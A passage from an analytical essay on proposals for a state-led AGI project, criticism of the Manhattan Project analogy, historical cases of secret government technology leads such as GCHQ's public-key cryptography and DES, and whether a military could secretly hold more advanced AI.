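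The board would vote at four points in a model's development: before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to more data or systems. At each point, technical staff would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that going further was acceptably safe. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases. US nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

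Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for AI much more capable than today's. A board that followed its rules strictly would probably have to pause the project, perhaps for a long time. The government would most likely have created the project to stay ahead of China, so the board would face the greatest pressure to approve a model just when it had the least evidence that the model was safe. The board's independence would depend on Congress passing a law and the president respecting it.

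Most of these features don't require state ownership. Congress could impose reporting rules, independent audits and protections for dissent on private companies. The White House Accord is a weaker, voluntary version of this. A centralised project's only unique advantage is the power to stop all American frontier training with a single decision.

### Bostrom's alternative: private companies with many owners

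Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model, in which one or more private companies would develop AGI and sell shares to individuals, pension funds and governments around the world, including rival governments. Foreign investors would then profit from American success and have some say in AGI development, which might make them less desperate to compete with the American effort or sabotage it.

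The US government would still regulate the companies and could block dangerous products. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or take their profits through special taxes. To make the promise credible, a company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several countries digital keys, so that its computers would stop working if enough of those countries objected to a seizure.

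The closest existing model is the defence industry. Companies such as Lockheed Martin are privately owned, but the government controls much of what they do because it is their main customer, grants their security clearances and stations its own inspectors in their factories. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be more vulnerable to seizure than an arms manufacturer, because it could earn enormous profits while destroying jobs instead of creating them.

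Bostrom also challenges the idea that a state project would be more representative. Americans make up only 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, its Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximum inequality). He estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. This comparison probably favours his proposal too much, because it uses the ownership of all shares, while a few founders and early investors might own most of an AGI company. In one of his examples, the founders' shares also carry 1,000 votes each.

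Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 moved the industry closer to Bostrom's model and strengthened his claim that private capital can pay for AGI research. But the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened another of his premises, that governments will respect the independence of AI companies. Foreign investors have good reason to question how much influence their voting rights would give them in a crisis.

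### Belfield's alternative: a partnership between allies

Belfield proposes that the United States, other democracies and leading companies form a partnership to build shared data centres and train frontier models in them. Allied governments would be partners instead of shareholders. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme as an example to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which shows how countries can share expensive equipment but has little military importance. The United States leads the F-35 programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies contribute money in return for technology, work and earlier access to the aircraft.

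He ranks his proposal against private and national projects on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

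Belfield ranks the partnership first on five properties but last on feasibility, and its other advantages mean little if governments cannot set it up. The ranks are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim that they settle the question.

The F-35 is also a discouraging example because, as Belfield acknowledges, the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. He gives its initial research cost as $400 billion, but that figure is closer to US auditors' estimate for developing and buying the whole American fleet.

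The financial case for the partnership has weakened. Belfield expected the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. The largest American technology companies now spend on that scale, although they may have to borrow to continue. If lenders became reluctant, sharing the cost among allies would look much more attractive.

### RAND's alternative: keep the options open

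A 2026 RAND paper recommends that the United States avoid committing to any single approach for now. This "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, aims to secure an advantage for the United States while ensuring that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence and keeps control of its future. The government would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, modernise its security agencies and prepare the public for disruption.

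RAND compares seven possible strategies:

- **Dominance:** the United States leads and suppresses its rivals.
- **Co-development:** it builds superintelligence with other countries, including China.
- **Preparedness:** it relies on voluntary commitments, independent testing and plans for accidents.
- **Moratorium:** countries agree to stop AI development above certain limits and check that others have done so.
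- **Deterrence:** the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents or destroys foreign projects.
- **Continuity of society:** if everything else fails, it builds protected settlements where some people could survive.
- **Acceleration:** it relies on markets and rapid improvement to produce safety along the way.

The best choice depends on five uncertainties: how soon AI will become too dangerous, whether people can live safely alongside it, whether countries can agree to limit its development, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. A state-led project makes most sense if a decisive lead is possible and the government can keep it. If AI will soon become too dangerous and countries can agree to stop, spending the same effort on monitoring would be wiser.

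Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current US policy is closest to acceleration. He compares this approach to improving a car's engine without fitting seatbelts or brakes. Eight days after he wrote this, the White House Accord moved policy slightly towards preparedness but created no binding duties.

Flexibility is sensible when so much is uncertain, but it costs money, and Congress has already refused to fund the Genesis Mission in full. Some options also disappear with time, since the government cannot easily restrict chips that companies have already sold or recall models that people have already copied. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race and recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

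### Criticism of the Manhattan Project framing

Comparing AI to the bomb can influence policy even when nobody proposes a government takeover of AI development. Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. The Manhattan Project put speed first, but in Gibbons's view the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

Gibbons does think that comparing company heads to a president with sole launch authority is a useful warning against giving one person so much power. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons. A state-led project might not solve this problem for AI, since it could give the president authority over the most advanced models too.

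Other critics object to the goal implied by the comparison with the Manhattan Project. CAFE's *Is America really at war over AI* points out that the order launching the Genesis Mission, which concerns scientific research, invokes a programme to build a bomb instead of the moon landings or the Human Genome Project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* opposes the congressional commission's call for an AGI project because the nuclear arms race brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

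The framing also assumes that there is a race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warned AI researchers not to repeat the mistake of the physicists who thought they were racing Germany. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". China is spending heavily on chips, and the Shenzhen project shows how urgently it wants its own supply, but this is weaker evidence that it is racing to build AGI. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) accepts that there is a race but draws a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, arguing that China is benefiting from steady research funding and investment in talented people.

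A more basic objection is that the two efforts have almost opposite economic structures. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* contrasts private AI development with a bomb programme that the government started and controlled throughout. The article exaggerates the government's early role, because physicists and private foundations did much of the work before the Army took over. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) focuses on how investors finance AI, and argues that stopping the AI boom might cause a stock-market crash, whereas ending the Manhattan Project would not have. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of his newspaper column, Tooze adds that when the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe, people immediately suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their own businesses.

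The growth of AI investment in 2025 and 2026 has strengthened Tooze's argument. This growth also gives a government a reason to avoid both a takeover and a long pause, since either could lower the value of companies whose shares many voters own.

Tallarita (2026) treats the bomb as a useful precedent. *Why would anyone build it?* examines why scientists kept working on a weapon that they knew could destroy civilisation, and finds that their reasons closely resemble those of AI developers today. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, someone will almost certainly build it. This doesn't answer Gibbons directly, and they could both be right, since researchers may have similar reasons to continue whether they work for an army or a company. But the comparison leaves out an important difference in who could stop the work. Roosevelt could have cancelled the Manhattan Project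 with one order, while stopping frontier AI today would require several companies and at least two governments to agree.

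## Military technologies that were ahead of public knowledge

Most Americans knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until August 1945, so people may suspect that armed forces and intelligence agencies are always hiding something equally advanced. One way to test this is to measure a state's secret lead, the time between its classified achievement of a technology and the technology's public discovery or disclosure, whichever comes first. Outsiders often make the same discovery decades before the government discloses its own, so measuring only to the official disclosure overstates the lead.

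### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the setting that scrambles and unscrambles the text. Distributing these keys was slow and expensive for armies. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares it to Bob leaving open padlocks at every post office. Anyone can lock a box with one, but only Bob has the key.

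James Ellis worked on secure communications at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he traces the idea of non-secret encryption to a 1944 Bell Telephone report. The report proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. Ellis realised that people could communicate securely without a shared secret if the receiver took part in the encryption. His January 1970 report proved that such a system could exist, but the one it described relied on impossibly large tables of numbers. In *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, Cocks (2008) recalls that GCHQ's chief mathematician was impressed but unsure how to use the idea, and that three more years of study produced nothing useful.

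Clifford Cocks, a number theorist, had been at GCHQ for about six weeks when a colleague described the problem to him in 1973. He worked out a solution that night. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Reversing this requires P and Q, which are extremely hard to find from N if they are large enough.

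In an example with small numbers, P is 5 and Q is 7, so N is 35. To send the number 2, the sender calculates 2³⁵, divides it by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The receiver can use 5 and 7 to work out that the power 11 reverses the process. Dividing 18¹¹ by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number.

In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a different method. Two people choose secret numbers, a and b, and exchange the remainders of xᵃ and xᵇ after division by a large public number. Each raises the remainder they receive to the power of their own secret number and divides again, so both get the remainder of xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

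Academics in the United States soon made all three discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in early 1976, about six years after Ellis's report. That November they published a method that matched Williamson's second one, two years after he thought of it and three months after he wrote it up. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now called RSA in April 1977, three years and four months after Cocks's report. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* dates all the British work to 1973, but the original reports were written between 1970 and 1976.

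GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he was about to give a public talk and expected people to ask whether he had helped invent the early methods. Academics had been hearing rumours for years. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel.

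GCHQ gained little from inventing public-key cryptography first. It considered building a system but decided that the necessary hardware would be slow and too expensive. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, so an expensive system would have defeated the purpose. The first commercial products appeared around 1985, long after academics had published the methods.

Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ never understood the significance of what it had found. He is wrong that GCHQ failed to see public-key cryptography as a way to solve the problem of key management, since Ellis started from that problem. But GCHQ did miss digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message. Its staff worried that an enemy could impersonate the other party, and in his slides Cocks credits Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper with showing Ellis the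 answer.

### DES and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became a US government standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check the design because, as NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* explains, few people in companies or universities had expertise in encryption.

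The government published the whole Data Encryption Standard (DES) but not the reasons for its design. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using eight tables called S-boxes. Many people suspected that the NSA had chosen their numbers to create a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let it read messages. The Senate Intelligence Committee asked IBM why it would not publish all its design criteria. IBM answered that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information and that the agency had asked IBM not to discuss it publicly.

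The secret was a method of attack now known as differential cryptanalysis. An attacker takes two messages that differ in a known way, gets the target's machine to encrypt both, and compares the results. In each round, the cipher combines the message with part of the key using an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If a and b are parts of the two messages and k is part of the key, then:

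(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. The S-boxes make this harder because a given input difference can produce several output differences, but some of these are more common than others. If the attacker finds a pair of messages whose differences follow a likely pattern through nearly all the rounds, the attacker can learn something about the key from the encrypted text.

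Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how IBM's designers had guarded against this. They made sure that no S-box would turn a given difference into any particular result more than a quarter of the time. They also arranged the cipher so that, on average, at least 1.6 S-boxes per round would affect the pattern. An attacker has to predict about 12 rounds, or 19 S-boxes. If the S-boxes behave independently, the chance of success for any one pair is therefore no better than:

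(1/4)¹⁹ ≈ 1 in 275 billion

The best published attack was even harder. It required the target's own machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages, more than a thousand terabytes of text.

The IBM team that designed the DES cipher knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Parts of the method appeared in public research in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, soon followed by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer. This early attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the full cipher. IBM was therefore 14 to 16 years ahead of public research, and its role became fully public only after 20 years. The NSA may have known the method before IBM did, which would make its lead longer.

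Coppersmith helped to design DES and wrote his paper partly to dispel the trapdoor theory, so he had an interest in the answer. But the public research supports him. Biham and Shamir showed that the S-boxes, whose unexplained design people had suspected of hiding a trapdoor, resisted the attack much better than random ones would have.

The suspicion was partly right, however. The NSA had protected DES against a secret attack, but it had also made the obvious attack, trying every key, easier for anyone with enough computing power. A declassified NSA history, quoted in an encyclopaedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, says that the agency helped to strengthen the S-boxes while trying to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which allowed only 1/256 as many keys as 64 bits would have. According to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*, a machine costing $220,000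 found a DES key this way in a few days in 1998.

### Stealth aircraft and reconnaissance satellites

A stealth aircraft reflects very little radar energy back to the transmitter, mostly because of its shape. Lockheed's engineers used equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962, but the method for turning those equations into an aircraft that could fly was secret.

Lockheed Martin's *F117 Fast Facts* dates the first flight of its stealth demonstrator, Have Blue, to December 1977. The F-117 attack aircraft first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-117 Nighthawk*. The Pentagon did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988, seven years and five months after its first flight.

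The public had learned of stealth technology much earlier. In August 1980, less than three years after Have Blue flew, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that radar would struggle to detect. Speculation about a secret aircraft peaked when an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986, according to The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk*. One toy company was already selling a model of an imagined stealth fighter that looked nothing like the F-117.

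Keeping the F-117 secret made it harder to use. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the Pentagon disclosed the aircraft so that commanders could fully include it in their war plans. The Air Force also expected disclosure to improve relations with the crews' families and with communities near the base. Even then, it had briefed only members of Congress on the armed services and appropriations committees.

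Reconnaissance satellites stayed officially secret for much longer. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a satellite programme run by the CIA and the Air Force. The government described the launches as part of a scientific programme called Discoverer. President Carter publicly acknowledged in October 1978 that the country used photographic satellites, and President Clinton ordered the release of Corona's pictures in February 1995, more than 34 years after the first recovery.

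Those 34 years are a poor measure of the secret lead, because officials were hiding how good the pictures were more than the existence of the satellites. Newspapers had discussed American plans for spy satellites before Corona worked, and the Soviet Union could track the launches. The 1972 arms-control agreements even protected "national technical means" of verification, a phrase both governments understood to include satellites.

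Corona satellites took far better pictures than private companies could offer. From 1967 their best cameras could distinguish objects about two metres across. The first commercially owned satellite to take sharper pictures, IKONOS, reached orbit in 1999, but much of that 32-year gap was due to the cost of satellites and to government restrictions on selling detailed pictures. Stealth was also difficult to copy. No other country put a stealth combat aircraft into service until China did in 2017, almost 30 years after the Pentagon revealed the F-117.

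### When the government was behind or got it wrong

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Each call would also carry a block of data containing the chip's identifier and an encrypted copy of the key for that call.

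A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in less than an hour, then make an encrypted call that investigators could not unlock. This defeated the purpose of the chip, although it did not let anyone else listen to the call. Companies and civil-liberties groups already opposed Clipper, few people bought it, and the government had largely abandoned it by 1996.

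The cipher itself was much better. The NSA declassified it in 1998, and researchers have never published a practical attack on the full version. The agency was good at designing ciphers but still made a simple mistake in the system around this one. Because it worked in secret, few outsiders could check the design before the government announced it.

GCHQ also fell behind in the field it had started, as outsiders quickly began to have ideas that it had not had. Ellis admits that nobody at the agency had anticipated Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's knapsack system, another form of public-key encryption that academics described in 1977. Missing it did little harm, because Shamir broke the system a few years later.

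### What helps a government keep a long lead

The table compares these cases. "Secret lead" is the time until the first public discovery or disclosure, and the next column is the time until the government or company gave its own account.

| Case | Secret lead | Time to official account | Cost and people | Commercial demand | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 6 years | Nearly 28 years | Salaries of a few researchers | Little at first | Rumours among academics |
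| Cocks's method (RSA) | 3 years 4 months | 24 years | One mathematician's idea | Little at first, then very large | Rumours among academics |
| Williamson's second method (Diffie–Hellman) | 2 years | 23 years | One mathematician's idea | Little at first, then very large | Rumours among academics |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14 to 16 years | 20 years | Ten named IBM developers, plus consultants and NSA staff | Banks wanted secure ciphers | Unexplained S-boxes in a published standard |
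| Stealth | Under 3 years for the technology, over 7 for the F-117 | The same | 59 production aircraft and a dedicated base | None | A crash and press speculation |
| Corona satellites | Almost none for their existence, longer for picture quality | 18 years to admit such satellites, 34 to release pictures | More than 100 launches | Little at first | Launches and orbits |
| Clipper chip | None shown | Cipher released after 5 years | An NSA design team | Little for a chip the government could unlock | Sold openly |

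Official accounts of secret work have often taken 20 or 30 years to appear, but none of the secret leads in cryptography lasted that long. People sometimes claim that the NSA is 20 or 30 years ahead of public research, perhaps partly because they confuse these two lengths of time.

The number of people who knew a secret does not explain how long it lasted. One or two mathematicians made each of the GCHQ discoveries, and outsiders matched them within a few years. Although a small team makes leaks less likely, it cannot stop someone elsewhere from having the same idea. The Manhattan Project stayed secret for about three years despite its vast workforce.

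Whether outsiders were working on the same problem mattered more. When GCHQ began its work, governments employed most of the world's serious cryptographers. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) describes the NSA as having had almost a monopoly on expertise in 1972. But computer networks gave academics their own reasons to study key distribution. Fewer outsiders had a reason to develop differential cryptanalysis until DES gave them a widely used cipher to attack. Many of the first academic cryptographers, who went on to end the NSA's lead, learned by trying to break DES, which the agency had helped to design.

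The NSA had some influence over what outsiders published. In July 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society by letter that publishing cryptography papers might break export rules, which caused a public row. The agency later persuaded academics to accept a voluntary review of papers before publication, but the reviewers asked for few changes. It had more success with IBM, which wanted its cipher to become a government standard and agreed to keep the method secret.

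Commercial demand usually shortens a lead because companies hire researchers, sell products and publish their results. Stealth had no civilian buyers, and few companies could have afforded their own satellites in the 1960s. Frontier AI is very different because it has many paying customers. DES is an exception. Banks wanted better ciphers, but the reasoning behind its design stayed secret for well over a decade because banks could use the cipher without knowing why it worked.

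A government can also keep a lead longer if it can use the technology without revealing it. An agency can use a code-breaking method for years without the target noticing, whereas an aircraft may crash and a satellite follows an orbit that other countries can track. Governments hid the performance of large machines more often than their existence. Seven cases are too few to say how much each of these conditions matters, particularly as five come from cryptography.

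### The secrets that nobody can count

These cases show that long leads are possible, but not how common they are. Ellis writes that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only after it has no further use. Historians can therefore study only the cases that governments no longer need to keep secret and those that outsiders discovered first.

Historians can measure only the secret leads that have become public, so they tend to underestimate how long such leads last. Suppose a government makes ten secret discoveries in the same year. Outsiders repeat five of them after 5 years, and the other five stay secret for 40 years. A historian writing 20 years after the discoveries would know about only the first five and would conclude that secret leads last 5 years, although the true average is 22.5 years.

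The selection of cases also makes leads over public knowledge look more common than they are. People remember GCHQ's early discovery because it was surprising, but few write histories of the many fields in which an agency relied on the same published research as everyone else.

Requests for old documents can also take many years. In *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, Schneier (2021) drew attention to an internal history that the NSA wrote in 1996. According to a reader's comment on his article, someone requested the history in November 2009 and received the final reply more than eleven years later.

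Public-key cryptography is the best documented of these cases, but the public record of it may still be incomplete. Schneier noted in 1998 that the NSA had sometimes claimed to have invented it before hearing of it from the British or the press. If that is true, the American lead could have been longer than six years. GCHQ has published dated reports by Ellis and Cocks, but the NSA has not published any that would settle its own claim.

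## Whether a military could already hold more advanced AI

People who suspect a hidden AI programme usually cite the atomic bomb, which the US government kept secret from nearly all of Congress, and from Harry Truman while he was vice president. They argue that the government could be hiding something similar now, perhaps inside companies that only appear to be private.

In an online forum discussion of Tabarrok's reply to Aschenbrenner, one commenter put the chance that AI had already become a Manhattan Project at more than 99.9999 per cent, arguing that no army or intelligence agency could have missed its importance. Another answered that leading researchers had not vanished from public life, and that members of Congress seemed to be struggling with the subject for the first time. The reply was that Congress had not known about the bomb either, and that outsiders cannot tell whether researchers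 at "private" companies are really part of a government effort. The sceptic conceded that outsiders cannot be sure, but thought every visible sign suggested that AI had not become such a project.

Ignorance in Congress is weak evidence about whether a secret programme exists, because members would look equally puzzled if there were a well-hidden one or none at all. The point about researchers is stronger, but how strong depends on how well the Manhattan Project was actually concealed.

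### How well the US government hid the bomb

At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money Congress had approved for other things. By 1944 this was no longer enough, and congressional leaders agreed to hide $800 million under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, says only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. She found no sign in the floor debates that anyone else had asked.

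Many more legislators knew that something large and secret was going on. In his February 1945 *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) described telling a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. Members had also heard about it from constituents, which was hard to avoid because the project employed 120,000 people. One member, Albert Engel of Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing him what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

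Edmondson says Engel realised something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge because officials kept refusing to let him visit. Truman had come across the project in a similar way. In June 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, his Senate committee on defence waste asked about land purchases near what became the Hanford plant. Henry Stimson asked him to leave the site alone, and he agreed. The government kept the project secret from both men partly because they accepted a wartime request not to look further.

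In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published a columnist's account of a "mystery city" in New Mexico. It named Los Alamos and J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave a plausible population and mentioned rumours of huge explosions. It also repeated a theory that Oppenheimer was developing a beam to stop aircraft engines. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that wartime censorship was voluntary, but that the censors stopped *Time* from running a related story. Leslie Groves considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. Germany and Japan do not seem to have used the article, which Wellerstein attributes partly to luck.

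This was one leak among many. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that security officers handled over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching the wrong people. Most involved careless talk. In 1943 the officers investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington.

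Concealment failed against the Soviet Union. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) notes that the project's internal history was mistaken when it claimed in 1944 that quick action had kept spies from getting any substantial information. In October 1944, the *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)* reported that his agency was still working to get more detail on uranium research abroad. Groves had accepted some of this risk. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how he put finishing the bomb quickly first and cleared Oppenheimer in July 1943, even though an investigator had reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party.

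The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can hide the purpose of an enormous programme from the public for about three years in wartime, but poor evidence that it can hide the programme's existence, or keep its purpose or existence secret from a rival with good spies.

### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals and found no articles on fission, a subject that had filled them before the war. According to Scientific Russia, the scientists who had written those articles were not publishing anything new either. Flerov concluded that fission research abroad had become a secret military project to build a bomb. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science and to Stalin.

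Flerov's inference from the missing authors was good, because a field's leading researchers seldom all stop publishing together, even when their subject goes out of fashion. But he could not tell from their silence how far the work had got. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, when the government was spending very little on fission, so someone reasoning the same way then would have inferred a bomb programme about two years before the Army had one.

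Flerov's letters probably also get too much credit for the Soviet bomb. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that Soviet intelligence reported on the British and American work soon after the German invasion of June 1941. According to an archive's summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenty Beria, scientists and spies together prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

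### Looking for a hidden AI programme

Missing papers would tell a modern Flerov much less, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

The disappearance of leading researchers would be stronger evidence of a secret programme today than in 1942. Many wartime physicists had left their universities for radar and other secret work, so few outsiders found their absence strange, but AI researchers have no such cover. If a few hundred of them left OpenAI, Google or Anthropic without a known employer, as Aschenbrenner's scenario would require, their colleagues and investors would notice. A programme could avoid this by hiring unknown graduates and working slowly, but it would then be competing with the best-paid researchers in the field.

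A state project inside a nominally private company would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to disappear. The arrangement has a precedent, since private contractors employed most of the people who built the bomb. But unlike DuPont, which made plutonium only for the government, the AI companies sell models to millions of customers and raise money from investors who expect a return. Anthropic has also spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court, and it would be very odd for a government that secretly controlled the company to forbid its own contractors to use Claude. A small classified team within a company is far more plausible than a whole company acting as a front.

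A secret project might leak sooner than it did in the 1940s, because reporters no longer work under wartime censorship. Edmondson heard from people in Congress who doubted that anyone could keep such a secret there now. She was less sure, since the senior members who would learn of it tend to keep quiet, and some CIA activities still do not appear in the published spending bills. People also might not believe a leak. A commenter in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the public could dismiss true claims about a company's dangerous AI as more hype.

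Foreign spies would probably find out about a secret military AI programme before the public did. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the RAND researcher Sella Nevo says that a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest of RAND's five security levels. No AI company had come close to that level when Belfield wrote in 2024. But a rival that discovered the programme might say nothing. Stalin gave no sign that he already knew about the bomb when Truman hinted at it in July 1945.

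Militaries' own behaviour is better evidence. The Pentagon relied on Claude, a commercial model, even in classified systems. A military with a much better general model of its own would have little reason to depend on Claude, although it might reserve that model for a few specialists and give everyone else a commercial one.

People who have studied the question closely also treat a state project as something still to come. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the government could set one up, drawing on over 100 interviews, including with intelligence professionals and staff at leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner also predicted a future project in *IV. The Project*. This is only weak evidence against a secret programme already existing, because anyone who knew of one would have had to keep quiet about it.

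### What a frontier training run would take to hide

The physical requirements can be estimated. If the largest training runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year since Grok 3, one in late 2026 would use roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. With Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed and a run of 100 days, the number of H100-equivalent chips it needs is:

5 × 10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 2 × 8,640,000) ≈ 720,000

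At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips at the end of 2025, those would draw about 0.8 gigawatts. Berg and Ho's prices put the hardware at around $25 billion in 2026, or $32 billion with buildings and other costs. (The run itself would use up only about $2 billion of this if the equipment lasted four years.)

A model built on that scale would only match the companies' models. To be two years ahead through computing power alone, a secret programme would need 16 to 25 times as much. The table is based on 2026 prices and an assumed world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, twice the stock at the end of 2025.

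| | Level with the largest runs of late 2026 | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.8 to 1.25 × 10^29 FLOP |
| H100-equivalents | 720,000 | 12 to 18 million |
| Share of the world's AI chips | 2% | 29% to 45% |
| Power | 0.8 gigawatts | 13 to 20 gigawatts |
| Cost of chips and buildings | $32 billion | $500 billion to $800 billion |
| Share of the fiscal 2027 US defence request | 2% | 35% to 54% |

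The US government could conceivably hide the smaller programme. It publishes little more than the totals for its intelligence budget, which was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024. A $32 billion programme would take a tenth of that budget for three years, leaving less for other intelligence work, but this might be possible if the armed forces shared the cost. The Pentagon may not need to hide the money, since it has openly requested $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal".

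Hiding the site would be harder but still possible. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 data-centre sites, which hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is presumably ordinary commercial equipment in smaller or less documented places, but the government could hide 2 per cent of the world's chips there, especially if it divided them between several sites or rented space from a cloud company.

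The larger programme, by contrast, would need roughly a third of all existing AI chips while companies were waiting to buy them, and more electricity than New York City uses on average. Chipmakers' accounts alone would probably reveal it.

A better algorithm could shrink these numbers. If a secret team found a way to train the same model with a twentieth of the computing power, it could be two years ahead with the smaller programme. GCHQ's mathematicians made discoveries of comparable importance with almost no budget, but they had few competitors outside government, and academics still caught up within six years. A secret AI team would be competing with thousands of company researchers who are looking for the same savings and have far more chips for experiments. It could once have offset this disadvantage by reading everyone else's papers while publishing nothing, but the companies now share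 much less.

### Four kinds of military advantage

The suspicion that "the military has better AI" covers several claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

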